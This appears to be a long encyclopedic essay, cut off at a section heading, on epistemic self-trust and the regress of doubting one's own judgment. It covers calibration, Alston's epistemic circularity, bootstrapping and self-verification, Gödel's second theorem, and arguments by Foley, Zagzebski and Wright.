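# Epistemic self-trust and the regress of doubting one's own judgment

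## What it is to trust or doubt one's own judgment

Epistemic self-trust is a person's reliance on their own faculties and judgment to reach the truth, without first having proved them reliable. Epistemic self-doubt is doubt about whether one's own faculties or judgments are good guides to the truth. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief. Someone who reads a clock trusts their eyes, and someone who adds up a bill a second time doubts their arithmetic a little. Philosophers study self-trust and self-doubt because a person who doubts their own judgment has to use that same judgment to do it, which isn't so when they doubt a colleague's.

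Descartes worried in the seventeenth century about whether he could trust his own judgment, but self-trust became a topic in its own right only recently. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, attributes the delay to classical foundationalism, the view that some basic beliefs are immune from error and that anyone who reasons carefully from them can be sure of being mostly right. Most philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century held some version of this view, which seemed to leave little need for self-trust, but most have since given it up.

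### Judgments about the world and judgments about oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* retells a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor has just settled on a diagnosis of embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. "The patient has an embolism" is a first-order judgment, which is about the world. "I diagnose badly when I am this tired" is a second-order judgment, which is about how good her first-order judgment is. If she is rational, the thought about her tiredness will make her somewhat less confident in the diagnosis, and she will go over the case again or ask a colleague.

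A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. The doctor might hold the diagnosis at 0.9 before the remark and at 0.7 after it. Reliability is how often a faculty or method gives true results, so if eight in ten of her embolism diagnoses are correct, her reliability on embolisms is 80%. Calibration is a match between confidence and how often one is right. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days with that forecast.

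Calibration also has an exact form. Write P(q) for a person's credence in some proposition q, and PR for objective probability, the real chance of a thing's being so. The person's calibration curve is then

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

which reads: when this person believes q to degree x, the chance that q is true is y. The person is calibrated on q if y equals x all along the curve. A doctor whose diagnoses are right 70% of the time when she is 90% sure has x = 0.9 and y = 0.7, and is overconfident. Psychologists who measure such curves find that high confidence tends to be overconfidence (eyewitnesses are a well-known example), though the curves differ with the person, the profession and the circumstances.

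Reliability and calibration are different, though easily confused. Someone who guesses at coin tosses and is 50% confident in each guess is perfectly calibrated, but the guesses are useless for predicting the tosses. A doctor who is right 95% of the time but never more than 70% sure is highly reliable and badly calibrated. She doubts herself too much, which is as much a mistake as doubting too little, even if people usually blame it less.

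Doubt about one's judgment also differs from ordinary doubt about the matter being judged. In another of Christensen's cases, a pilot works out in flight that there is plenty of fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the planned one, then sees that the altimeter reads 10,500 feet. At that height, hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen) can impair judgment, and people rarely notice it coming on. If the pilot had seen fuel leaking from the tank, that would have been evidence against the conclusion. The altimeter reading bears only on whether the pilot did the sum properly. Philosophers call both considerations defeaters, because each removes or weakens the justification for a belief, but Christensen pointed out that the altimeter reading does this only for the pilot. A person on the ground who did the same sum from the same instrument readings would have no reason to give up the result.

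Second-order considerations should not always override one's own judgment. If a known practical joker says with a smirk that there was a drug in one's coffee, one may carry on as before. But when a witness sees a murder at close range and then learns how overconfident eyewitnesses generally are, she has good evidence on both sides, and it is not obvious how to weigh what she saw against what she has learned about eyewitnesses.

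### What self-trust consists in

On the common account, to trust oneself is to rely on faculties such as perception, memory, introspection and the ability to see that one step follows from another. In *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, Fricker (2014) defines relying on a fact as accepting it and planning or acting in a way that is likely to turn out well only if the fact holds. A driver who passes the last petrol station relies on there being enough petrol in the tank. Accepting is weaker than believing, since a person can accept a background assumption they have never thought about. So a person can rely on their memory without having any opinion about how good it is. They can even think it poor and keep using it, though with some inner conflict.

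Fricker distinguishes trust in one's own faculties from a driver's reliance on there being petrol in the tank. The driver could have checked the gauge, but nobody can check all their faculties without using them. Reliance on one's faculties therefore goes beyond the evidence for it and contains an element of what she calls epistemic faith.

Barker (2020), in *Principles of Disagreement, the Practical Case for Epistemic Self-Trust*, argues that merely relying on one's judgment does not amount to trusting it. His example is a hospital resident at the end of a long shift who decides that her patient needs more morphine, and then finds herself yawning and rubbing her eyes. Until then she could simply rely on her judgment, but now that its soundness is in question, Barker argues, she must either take some favourable attitude towards it or stop relying on it. The obvious attitude would be a belief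 that her judgment is reliable, but she has no time on the ward to work out what evidence bears on the matter, collect it and assess it. Barker's alternative is optimism, an idea he borrows from Karen Jones: a willingness to rely on one's way of forming beliefs and to think well of it, without having to believe that it is reliable. This explains how people get through a working day. It is less clear that it helps the resident, since someone who really is too tired to judge a dose could be just as optimistic, and Barker leaves open whether the resident could plausibly be optimistic at all.

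Others also include feelings in the definition. Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, adds positive feelings and confidence in one's own willpower to the disposition to rely. Foley, in *Self-Trust*, describes an attitude of confidence in one's ability to reach accurate judgments.

Katherine Dormandy gives the richest account in *Epistemic Self-Trust* (2020), which starts from trust between people. Trusting someone, as opposed to merely relying on them, means counting on them to come through because they care about you or your need, and holding them to norms, chiefly that they do their best within reason. Eyes and memories cannot care about anyone, and norms do not apply to them, so we can only rely on them, as we rely on a shelf to hold books. But Dormandy points out that people seeking the truth also decide what evidence to look at, which questions need more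 thought, and whether to get glasses or take a test for implicit bias. In making these decisions, they rely on themselves. That reliance becomes trust when they care about their own epistemic needs (for knowledge, and also for recognition as people who know things) and hold themselves to norms in meeting them. A child who does the least homework he can get away with relies on himself without trusting himself in this sense.

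Barker objects to any account modelled this closely on trust between people. We feel betrayed or resentful when a friend lets us down, but he doubts that it makes sense to speak this way about our own ways of forming beliefs, which can at most disappoint us. Dormandy thinks that people can feel betrayed by themselves, for instance after a sloppy error in research they cared about. They disagree less than their wording suggests, because Barker is talking about our ways of forming beliefs and Dormandy about the person who uses them. People often reproach themselves for having driven without their glasses, for example, though they rarely resent their eyesight.

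Dormandy also claims that self-trust in her sense gets better results than mere self-reliance. People who care about getting something right take more trouble over it, and people whom others trust tend to live up to that trust. She extends the second effect to people who trust themselves, which is plausible but rests on an analogy with trust between people.

The question of whether self-trust is unavoidable concerns the thin notion. A person can stop caring whether their beliefs are true, but they cannot have beliefs without relying on some faculty to form them. Dormandy accepts that this reliance is necessary. No one in the debate holds that more self-trust is always better. Jones (2021), in *From Group-Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust*, values well-calibrated self-trust, which roughly matches a person's actual competence. Tanesini likewise distinguishes a healthy form,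 confident optimism, from arrogant, timid and servile ones.

### Local and global doubt

Doubt about one's judgment is local when it concerns one faculty, subject or occasion, such as a doctor's diagnoses after a night without sleep, and global when it concerns all of one's judgment at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two famous doubters.

Socrates was sure that he did not know what piety, virtue and justice are, so he endorsed no particular answer and went about Athens asking other people for theirs. He doubted the answers, but not his ability to follow an argument or notice when a reply failed. He also kept many other beliefs, and could be confident that virtue benefits the soul without knowing what virtue is. This limited doubt is useful because, as he told the people he questioned, someone who already feels sure of the answer has no motive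 to look for it.

In the *Meditations*, Descartes wanted to discard all his beliefs and rebuild from nothing. Examining them one by one would have been an endless task, so he looked for reasons to doubt the faculties that produced them. If he might be dreaming, he had reason to doubt his senses and everything he had learned through them, even that he had hands. Doubt about a source extends to every belief that comes from it, but it also deprives the doubter of tools that Socrates kept.

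Socrates and Descartes both brought their first-order beliefs into line with their opinions of themselves. Socrates held back from answers he thought he did not have, and Descartes lost confidence in his belief about his hands. Self-doubt starts to look irrational when someone says "this is so, and I am in no position to tell", which neither man did. Even someone who doubts all their senses can still use reasoning, and needs it to get from "I might be dreaming" to "I should not rely on my eyes". The doubt becomes global only when it extends to reasoning as well, and then it is hard to see what the doubter could use to settle it.

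### Humility and its neighbours

Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, define intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Church and Barrett, in *Intellectual Humility*, criticize that definition and propose instead that humility is the virtue of accurately tracking how well founded one's beliefs are, so far as one could blamelessly tell. On their view it lies between arrogance and diffidence, so a person who underrates a well-founded belief also falls short of humility. This is close to calibration, except that a humble person can be blamelessly wrong about how well founded a belief is. Neither definition treats humility as a general lowering of confidence, though it is often mistaken for that.

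Suppose a passenger asks the same pilot whether there is enough fuel to reach the farther airport. A humble reply would be, "Yes by my figures, but the altitude may be affecting me, so I'm checking them." The pilot gives the judgment, names a particular limitation and does something about it.

A pilot who says "I'd put it at fifty-fifty" about a calculation is expressing low confidence, which is a low credence on whatever grounds. That may be exactly the right answer if hypoxia could be impairing the pilot's reasoning. If someone on the ground has confirmed the calculation, the same answer would be diffidence, because the pilot then has good reason to be more confident.

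To hedge is to qualify a statement with expressions of uncertainty, whether or not the uncertainty is real: "It would seem that we might have enough, though of course any calculation can go wrong." A passenger who hears this cannot tell whether to worry. The remark that calculations can go wrong is true of all of them, so it gives no information about this one.

A pilot who replies "I don't know, so I won't say" is abstaining, which means declining to answer because one judges that one does not know. Abstaining can be honest, but it also discards whatever information the pilot's calculation provided.

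When the pilot reasons "The controller says we have enough, so we have", they defer, putting another person's judgment in place of their own. Fricker distinguishes weak deference, which is accepting what someone says when one had no firm opinion, from strong deference, which is giving up a firm opinion for theirs. She thinks strong deference is right when one has positive evidence that the other person is more expert. According to Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, treating someone as an authority means letting their belief replace one's own reasons on the question, whereas ordinary testimony would only add to them. On Zagzebski's account, deference is justified by the deferring person's own conscientious judgment that they are more likely to reach the truth by following the authority. Deference therefore still requires self-trust, since the pilot has to judge that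 the controller is the right person to ask.

The wording of a single answer therefore does not show whether someone is humble. A pilot who took the altimeter seriously, had the figures checked and found them correct can humbly answer with a flat "Yes". There is some evidence that humility goes with firmness in people generally. In *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018) built a scale that measures humility as owning one's limitations. People who scored higher on it tended to be more assertive and less closed-minded. This correlation cannot show that humility makes people assertive, but it is evidence against equating humility with timidity.

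### Two difficulties

Two difficulties recur throughout the subject. The first, epistemic circularity, is that anyone who defends the reliability of their own judgment has to use that judgment to do so, much as a person who checks their memory against a diary must remember that the diary is theirs. The second is the regress of doubt. A tired doctor who thinks that tired doctors misdiagnose has formed that opinion while tired. If she therefore doubts that opinion, she will want an estimate of how reliable it is, which she can doubt in turn.

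Developers now train AI systems to admit that they can be wrong, but a system must use the same fallible judgment to decide when to admit it. It will state its errors with full confidence if it doubts itself too little, and hedge or withdraw correct answers if it doubts itself too much.

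## Why no one can test all their faculties without relying on them

People often check one faculty with another. Someone who half remembers a date looks it up, and someone who sees a stick that looks bent in water can run a hand along it. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asked what happens when someone tries to check all their faculties this way. He took the question from Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who asked whether it is rational to trust perception, memory, introspection, testimony and reasoning as we do. Alston argues that the checks soon become circular, but that this circularity is less damaging than one might fear.

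### Alston's argument

Alston calls perception, memory and other faculties sources of belief. A source is a habit of forming certain beliefs in response to certain experiences or other beliefs, as when someone sees a tree in front of them and comes to believe that it is there. He counts a source as reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations people normally meet, even if it would not do so in a world run by a deceiving demon.

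He starts from the premise that nobody is justified in thinking a source reliable without a reason. The reliability of eyesight is not self-evident, even if most people feel strongly inclined to accept it. The most obvious reason is a record of success. Suppose a woman tests her eyesight by listing several hundred beliefs based on what she saw, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window on Monday and a tree in the park on Tuesday. She finds that 97% of these beliefs were true and concludes that her eyes are reliable.

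The next premise is that she can draw up such a list only by using her senses. To find out whether there was a goldfinch, she has to look again, or listen to someone else who looked. A camera only postpones the use of the senses, since somebody has to look at the photographs, and if a machine reads the photographs, somebody has to read that machine's output. Alston imagines an ecology so exact that one could calculate where the goldfinch must have been, as astronomers worked out the position of Neptune before anyone had seen it. But the ecologists would have built their science on observations, and they would need more observations to know the state of the garden that morning.

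Less direct arguments for the reliability of the senses also rely on the senses. Perception lets us predict and control events, and independent observers usually agree about what is in front of them, which would be surprising if their senses misled them. But we have to look to find out that a prediction came true, and listen to observers to find out that they agree. Alston also considers an argument in the style of Wittgenstein that without reliable senses people would have no common language, and so could not ask whether their senses are reliable. He replies that this argument depends on the fact that people have to learn language, which we know only from observing them.

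Alston therefore suggests that perception is a basic source, by which he means that any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that same source. He finds it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too. He does not claim to have proved this, and he leaves open that an argument from pure reason, such as Descartes tried to give, might support the reliability of the senses without relying on them.

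Even that would not end the problem, because the last step of the argument does not require any source to be basic. Someone who supported the senses by pure reason would next have to support reason with another source, and then support that one. Human beings have only a few sources, so they would soon have to reuse one. For example, a man who checks his memory of a street against a photograph relies on his eyes. If he then has an optician test his eyes, he relies on his memory to name the letters on the chart.

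This differs from ordinary circular reasoning, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The woman's premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of her eyes. In practice, though, she assumes her eyes are reliable by accepting those premises because of what she saw. Someone who could learn about goldfinches in another way could use the same argument about her eyes without circularity.

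### Whether a circular argument can justify its conclusion

Alston thinks a person can justify the belief that their eyesight is reliable, even by an argument that relies on their eyesight. On his account, a person can justify a conclusion by an argument if they are justified in believing the premises, the premises support the conclusion, and they did not already need a justified belief in the conclusion in order to be justified in the premises. Circularity threatens only the last condition. Alston thinks the woman can meet it, since someone who believes there is a goldfinch because it looks that way, and who has no reason to think otherwise, is already justified without first establishing anything about her eyes. She relies on them, but a person can rely on something without having a justified belief about it. So she can begin with justified beliefs about goldfinches and end with a new justified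 belief about her eyesight. This works only if her eyes are actually reliable, because Alston holds that a way of forming beliefs can justify them only if it is reliable.

A critic could insist that the look of a thing justifies a belief only when the person also has a justified belief that looks are a good guide. Alston answers that looks plus this extra belief should then not be enough either, unless the person also has a justified belief that the combination is a good guide, and so on without end. At some point the critic has to accept that a condition is enough by itself to justify a belief, and Alston asks why the critic should not accept this "at the outset," for looks alone.

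Alston accepted that circular arguments have limits. They are useless against someone who refuses to rely on their eyes, since that person will not accept any entry on the list. They can help only someone who already relies on their eyes and wonders whether there is any reason to. Alston reads Descartes as being in this position in the *Meditations*.

No one can achieve what Alston calls full reflective justification either. That would require showing that a belief is justified and then doing the same for every premise used to show it. To show that her belief about the goldfinch is justified, the woman must appeal to the principle that beliefs based on looks are justified. That principle holds only if looks are reliable, so she must use the claim she set out to support as a premise, which makes her argument circular in the ordinary way and therefore useless. Alston compares justifying beliefs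 to tying things down with rope. We can tie down any one belief as securely as we like, but we cannot also tie down that rope and every further rope used to hold it.

In 1986 Alston thought that this was the only significant drawback, but he later grew less comfortable. In a passage from 1993, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reproduces, he observes that a crystal-ball gazer can reason in the same way. If crystal balls are reliable, the gazer can establish this from the record of past gazing, using the ball to confirm each success. But a gazer with a worthless ball can draw up an equally impressive record. Alston compared giving such an argument to offering "a stone instead of bread", because people ask about reliability to separate the sources they can trust from those they cannot, and the argument supports both equally.

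Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that Alston was right to worry about circular arguments and that their drawbacks are more serious than he thought. One drawback is social. To defend a principle such as "perception is reliable" against a challenge, a person has to give a reason that the challenger could recognize as a reason, given what the challenger already accepts. But only circular arguments are available for the most basic principles, and a challenger who doubts the source will also reject the premises, so nobody can defend their most basic principles to a person who really challenges them. Lynch and Silva do not think that this leads to scepticism. They think it matters because people in a civil society should be willing to give each other reasons, at least when a practical decision depends on which sources to trust.

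Their other objection concerns justification. Susan forms beliefs about her surroundings as we do. Sally, whenever she seems to see a lake, believes that there is no lake and that she is in the Matrix having an experience of one. She gets by because she always acts as though the lake were there. When they meet, Susan draws up a track record for her way of forming beliefs, then realizes that Sally could draw up an equally good one for her own. This troubles Susan so much that she stops believing perception is reliable, and Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame her. But if Alston is right, her track record still justifies the belief she has given up, and since she has read Alston, she justifiably believes that it does. She now doesn't believe something she thinks she has good reason to believe, which does seem blameworthy. Lynch and Silva find the principles that lead to this contradiction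 plausible, but conclude that we must give up either one of them or Alston's view.

The easiest assumption to give up is probably the one about Susan's opinion of her own justification. Meeting Sally may leave her track record as good as it was but mean that she is no longer entitled to be sure of it. Alston allowed for this in 1986, when he wrote that someone can justify a belief by a circular argument without being justified in thinking that they have done so. This reply saves his view, but Susan drew up the track record to decide whether to go on trusting her eyes, and justification she cannot recognize will not help her decide.

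### Bootstrapping and self-verification

Other philosophers reject circular arguments outright, and Jonathan Vogel's case of the fuel gauge is their best-known example. Roxanne's gauge works, but she has no evidence that it does and no other way to tell how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼" and she does the same. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record in her notes, and she concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and very few think Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge.

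*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) contrasts bootstrapping with self-verification, in which a person accepts a source's testimony about its own reliability. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" and believes him when he says yes.

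Barnett claims, with some qualifications, that Roxanne and Raymond go wrong as soon as they believe an unverified source about anything, and not through a special fault of circularity. Their conclusions about the source rest on that first mistake. He argues that no later step in Roxanne's reasoning is to blame. Suppose that she is justified in believing each reading. Then she must accept that the gauge was right each day, since this follows from what it read and what was in the tank. A gauge that gave one of five possible readings at random would be right ten days running about once in ten million trials. Someone who believed that the gauge had been right all ten times could not reasonably stay undecided about its reliability, so the fault must lie in believing the readings.

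This cannot be the whole story, because people can also bootstrap from a source that they have reason to trust. Charles knows that his barometer is either 95% or 100% reliable, so he may well believe what it reads. But if he treats each reading as certain, he will have a perfect record after a hundred days and infer that he owns the perfect kind. Barnett therefore replaces the all-or-nothing rule with one about degrees of confidence. A person should believe a source to the degree of its expected reliability (ER), which is the average of the reliabilities it might have, each weighted by its probability:

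ER = Σ r × P(reliability = r)

If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be right half the time, its expected reliability is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Charles's barometer has an expected reliability of 97.5%, so his mistake was to be certain. The rule applies when one has no other evidence on the question and no reason to trust one of the source's answers more than the opposite one.

In a more favourable version of Roxanne's case, a mechanic has given her grounds to be 90% confident that the gauge is perfect, and if it isn't, it picks one of its five readings at random. She should believe each reading to degree 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, which helps her decide whether to stop for petrol. After ten days, she should be about 90% confident that all ten readings were right, because they will be if the gauge is perfect and almost certainly won't be otherwise. But she was already 90%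 confident that the gauge was perfect, so provided that she had no idea beforehand what the readings would be, she has learned about the fuel from them but nothing about the gauge. This result follows from keeping her degrees of confidence consistent, without any special ban on circular reasoning, which supports Barnett.

Self-verification can do slightly better, because the islander might have answered "no". Suppose that an island has only knights and fools, in equal numbers, and that a visitor named Carol asks an islander, A, whether he is a knight. A knight would certainly say yes and a fool would say yes half the time, so after a "yes" the probability that A is a knight is

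(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

Carol's confidence started at 1/2, so she has learned something. But if she asks A whether another islander is a knight, a "yes" raises her confidence to 3/4. A's word about himself is weaker evidence, even though he is equally reliable on both questions. This is because a fool who is wrong about himself always calls himself a knight, while a fool who is wrong about someone else sometimes calls a knight a fool.

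Barnett is right to call this a selection bias whose direction varies with the case, though it looks like the special defect he denies. He says in his draft that the bias reverses for sources one already rates highly, but the arithmetic shows that it reverses for sources one rates poorly. If only one islander in five were a knight, A's claim to be one would raise Carol's confidence that he is from 0.2 to 0.33, while his word on an unrelated matter she thought equally unlikely would raise her confidence in it only to 0.27. A defect peculiar to circularity should not become an advantage when the proportion of knights changes.

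Passing one's own test is worth nothing, though, if one might be systematically wrong. Suppose knaves are back on the island, and knights, fools and knaves are equally common. A knave will always call himself a knight, just as a knight will. A "yes" therefore raises the probability of each from 1/3 to 2/5, lowers that of fool to 1/5, and leaves the islander's expected reliability at exactly 1/2. Barnett uses this result against Keith DeRose's defence of Descartes. DeRose had pointed out that people who use reason to examine their own reason might find it unreliable, so there is some value in not finding it unreliable. But Descartes feared that a demon had made his reason systematically wrong, and such reason could pass the test too.

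Barnett's claim therefore holds for gauges and islanders. Whether it also applies to eyesight and reasoning depends on how similar they are to gauges. Reid saw no difference, and thought that proving the soundness of reasoning by reasoning was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. If Reid is right, the woman with her list of goldfinches needs a prior reason to trust her eyes, and she can get one only from her own faculties. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers risk scepticism if they require people to know that a source is reliable before learning anything from it, but dropping the requirement makes it too easy for Roxanne to conclude that her gauge is reliable. Barnett would keep the requirement for external sources and drop it for a person's own faculties, so that using those faculties to examine themselves would involve no further fault. But he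 only sketches this proposal, and without a full argument for treating the two differently, his account of circularity does not settle whether the woman is justified.

### The parallel with Gödel's second theorem

Logic has a counterpart to this problem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so explicitly that a machine could check any proof. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation in it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, a result known as his second incompleteness theorem.

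The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the proof. By coding statements and proofs as numbers, Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence G which is equivalent, within a given system T, to "T does not prove G". If T did prove G, one could verify that proof inside T and so derive "T proves G", which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T itself, so T proves

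If T is consistent, then T does not prove G.

If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove "T does not prove G". That statement is equivalent to G, so T would prove G, which only an inconsistent system can do.

Even if such a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would reassure no one. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so it would pass this test too. For the same reason, Raymond learns nothing from a "yes" that a knave would also give. The logician Dan Willard has described arithmetical systems, too weak for Gödel's argument, that do prove their own consistency, but their proofs are no more reassuring.

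Mathematicians who trust a system can add its consistency as an axiom. For example, they can add the statement that ZFC is consistent to ZFC, the standard system of set theory, in which they can carry out most of mathematics. The resulting system, ZFC⁺, proves that ZFC is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. They can add the consistency of ZFC⁺ to get ZFC⁺⁺, or combine the whole infinite series into one system, but Gödel's theorem still applies. Anyone who doubts ZFC also has at least as much reason to doubt ZFC⁺, and therefore its proof that ZFC is consistent.

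Adding the statement that a system is consistent to its axioms is always safe if the axioms are true. If they are merely consistent, it can lead to a contradiction, as an example on Oxford University Press's blog (2016) shows. The example starts with a suitable consistent system, T1, and adds the false axiom that T1 is inconsistent. The resulting system, T2, is still consistent, because T1 cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the new axiom. But T2 contains everything in T1, so T2 can prove that it is itself inconsistent. Adding the true statement that T2 is consistent therefore produces a contradiction.

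According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorem concerns only what one can derive within a particular formal system, and mathematicians can show conclusively that many systems are consistent by arguing from outside them. A person who wants to test all their faculties at once, however, has no outside position to argue from.

In other respects the person is better off. Every statement follows from a single contradiction in a formal system, but people who contradict themselves do not go on to believe everything. Most of their beliefs can still be true, while even a consistent system such as T2 can contain false theorems. People also seldom need proof. Carol's move from 1/2 to 2/3 is the kind of modest progress that the theorem does not address. Gödel's result is a theorem, whereas Alston's claim that our main sources are basic is a plausible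 generalization from arguments that failed. The parallel therefore illustrates his point but is not evidence for it.

### What circularity establishes

Even if human faculties were perfect, people would have to use them to test them, and their arguments would be just as circular. The same would be true if the faculties were poor, so this circularity is no evidence that they are unreliable. Testing still has a point, because a faculty can fail a test that relies on it. For example, a man who reads the same sign twice and gets two different names has reason not to fully trust his eyesight, even though he used it to find this out.

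The sceptic is entitled to the narrower claim that nobody can prove their own reliability without already trusting some faculty. Alston grants this but holds that it doesn't limit what people can know or be justified in believing. Foley concludes from it that anyone who inquires must trust themselves to some extent.

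## Arguments that some self-trust is rationally unavoidable

Nobody can test all their faculties without relying on some of them. If someone decided to trust no faculty until it passed an independent test, no faculty would ever pass, and they would end up with no beliefs. Several philosophers have argued that this policy only seems careful, and that a rational person will trust their own faculties to some extent without proof.

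### Foley on inquiry

Since classical foundationalism failed, Foley argues in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, people have to inquire without any guarantee that their beliefs are mostly accurate:

1. Anyone who inquires into anything, including their own reliability, has to use their own faculties.
2. Nobody can defend those faculties as a whole without begging the question, that is, without already relying on them.
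3. Every inquirer therefore trusts their faculties further than they can defend them.
4. It cannot be irrational to lack a defence that nobody could have.
5. So all inquiry involves some self-trust, and this trust is not irrational.

Foley calls this an "intellectual leap of faith", a phrase that a review of the book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* (2005) highlights. The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which Fricker notes Foley leaves implicit. As she reconstructs it, "ought" implies "can" for beliefs as it does for actions. People cannot form any beliefs without using their faculties, so it cannot be true that they ought not to use them. She adds that this makes self-trust permissible only in the weak sense that nothing forbids it, which gives people no reason to think well of their faculties.

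Foley also counts a particular belief as rational if it would survive the person's own most severe criticism, given the aim of having accurate and comprehensive beliefs. Someone who never examines their faith in horoscopes still fails this test if the faith would collapse on examination. Foley expects that most people who examined their whole outlook would find that it supports the faculties that produced it, and he thinks nobody can do better than that. He accepts that a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer, could do equally well and still be wrong about almost everything.

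Fricker thinks that Foley worries too little that reflection might give people reason to distrust the faculties they are reflecting with. Foley discusses experiments in which people regularly commit certain fallacies, and he replies that people can learn from the results and reason better. This is a good answer to local doubt, since someone who learns that they tend to judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one can do the calculation on paper instead. But a person whose reflection cast doubt on all their reasoning would need that same reasoning to learn anything from the experiments.

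### Zagzebski on the desire for truth

Foley's argument applies to people who inquire, and a sceptic might decline to. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, argues that almost nobody is in a position to decline. Nearly all human beings want to find out what the world is like, and nearly all believe that they can. She thinks that even sceptics must want the truth, because otherwise there would be no point in being a sceptic. Her argument, with a step about inner conflict that she develops in her book *Epistemic Authority*, is this:

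1. People naturally want the truth and naturally believe that they can reach it.
2. When they reflect, they find that they have no non-circular support for this belief.
3. The discovery conflicts with the belief, which produces what Zagzebski calls dissonance.
4. A rational person resolves dissonance by restoring harmony among their mental states, and nobody can give up the belief and live a normal life.
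5. So a rational person restores harmony by trusting their faculties.

Zagzebski uses "trust" to mean having the same confidence in one's faculties as one would have with non-circular support. A person who trusts in this way assumes that their faculties are generally reliable and relies on them. This trust is more than bare reliance in Fricker's sense, and it is also reflective, since the person knows that the non-circular support is missing.

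Zagzebski (2017) argues in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that harmony matters because people detect errors through conflicts among their mental states, since nobody can step outside their own mind to compare their beliefs with the world. For example, someone who remembers turning off the sprinklers and then hears them come on gives up the memory. She also holds that self-trust is more basic than reasons. On her view, a reason for a belief is whatever a person who reflects conscientiously would take as a sign of its truth, and nobody has grounds to think that such signs indicate the truth unless they already trust themselves. If she is right, it is a mistake to demand a reason before trusting oneself.

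In *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015), Fricker argues against the fourth premise. She says that removing dissonance is different from being epistemically rational, and that the two sometimes conflict. Four reviewers of Zagzebski's book illustrate the problem with a father who has overwhelming evidence that his son has died in a war but cannot bring himself to believe it. He could remove the dissonance by discarding everything that conflicts with his belief that his son is alive.

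Zagzebski replies to the reviewers that the father would have to keep inventing reasons to distrust sources he had always trusted, since the evidence would keep coming and his son would never return. He would be trying to keep his belief whatever happened, rather than to believe what is true. So he would not be conscientious, which for her means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. The verdict is fair, but it faults him for not aiming at the truth, not for any lack of harmony. If he moved somewhere so remote that no more news could reach him, he might live in perfect harmony with very little effort, and his belief would be no more reasonable than before.

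Fricker therefore seems right that harmony does not make a belief rational. Self-trust may relieve an uncomfortable conflict, but this alone does not make it rational. Zagzebski also needs to claim that a person who cared only about the truth would resolve the conflict by trusting themselves fully. Such a person might instead become a little less confident that they can reach the truth.

### Wright on presuppositions

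In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, Crispin Wright (2004) argues that some warrants, or rational permissions to accept something, do not consist of evidence. He calls these entitlements. Sceptics argue that a person has no warrant to accept that they are awake, because they might be dreaming any test they carry out and so cannot get evidence that they are awake. Wright grants that the person cannot get this evidence, but argues that it does not follow that they have no warrant.

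Suppose someone counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. The count is worth something only if their eyes and memory were working and no books were popping in and out of existence. Wright calls a proposition a presupposition of an inquiry if doubting it beforehand would commit a person to doubting that the inquiry was competent or meaningful. A person is entitled to a presupposition if they have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without limit. The argument for such entitlements can be set out in five steps:

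1. Every inquiry has presuppositions that the inquirer has not checked.
2. Checking them takes another inquiry, which has unchecked presuppositions of its own.
3. If these are no more secure than the original ones, checking never reaches a natural stopping point and adds no security.
4. Responsible inquiry cannot demand an endless series of checks.
5. So where an inquiry is valuable enough and there is no particular reason for doubt, the inquirer may trust its presuppositions without evidence.

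Wright thinks that trying to do more would only result in "cognitive paralysis". He also explains why the inquirer needs trust, not just a willingness to act on an assumption. A starving Robinson Crusoe can eat a strange fruit on the assumption that it is edible while remaining undecided about whether it is. But a person who is undecided about whether their eyes work cannot rationally conclude from seeing snow that it is snowing.

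One worry is that trust without evidence will undermine every belief that rests on it. Wright calls this the problem of leaching and compares it to rising damp. If someone merely trusts that their eyes work, they seem merely to trust, rather than know, that there are 26 books. In his sharper version of the worry, accepting something without evidence is a risk, and whatever depends on it seems to carry the same risk, but knowledge is supposed to be safe.

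Wright replies that the risk passes to a different belief, the person's belief that their evidence about the books is reliable. If that evidence is in fact reliable, the person knows how many books there are. Wright therefore keeps first-order knowledge but gives up the claim to know that one knows. This leaves second-order judgments at risk, and those are the judgments that self-doubt is about.

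Wright also admits that his argument covers only whether a faculty is working properly on a given occasion. It does not establish that there is a material world or that other people have minds. In those cases, he says, the trouble is that nobody has any idea how to begin a justification, not that it would go on for ever.

### Enoch and Schechter on projects nobody should give up

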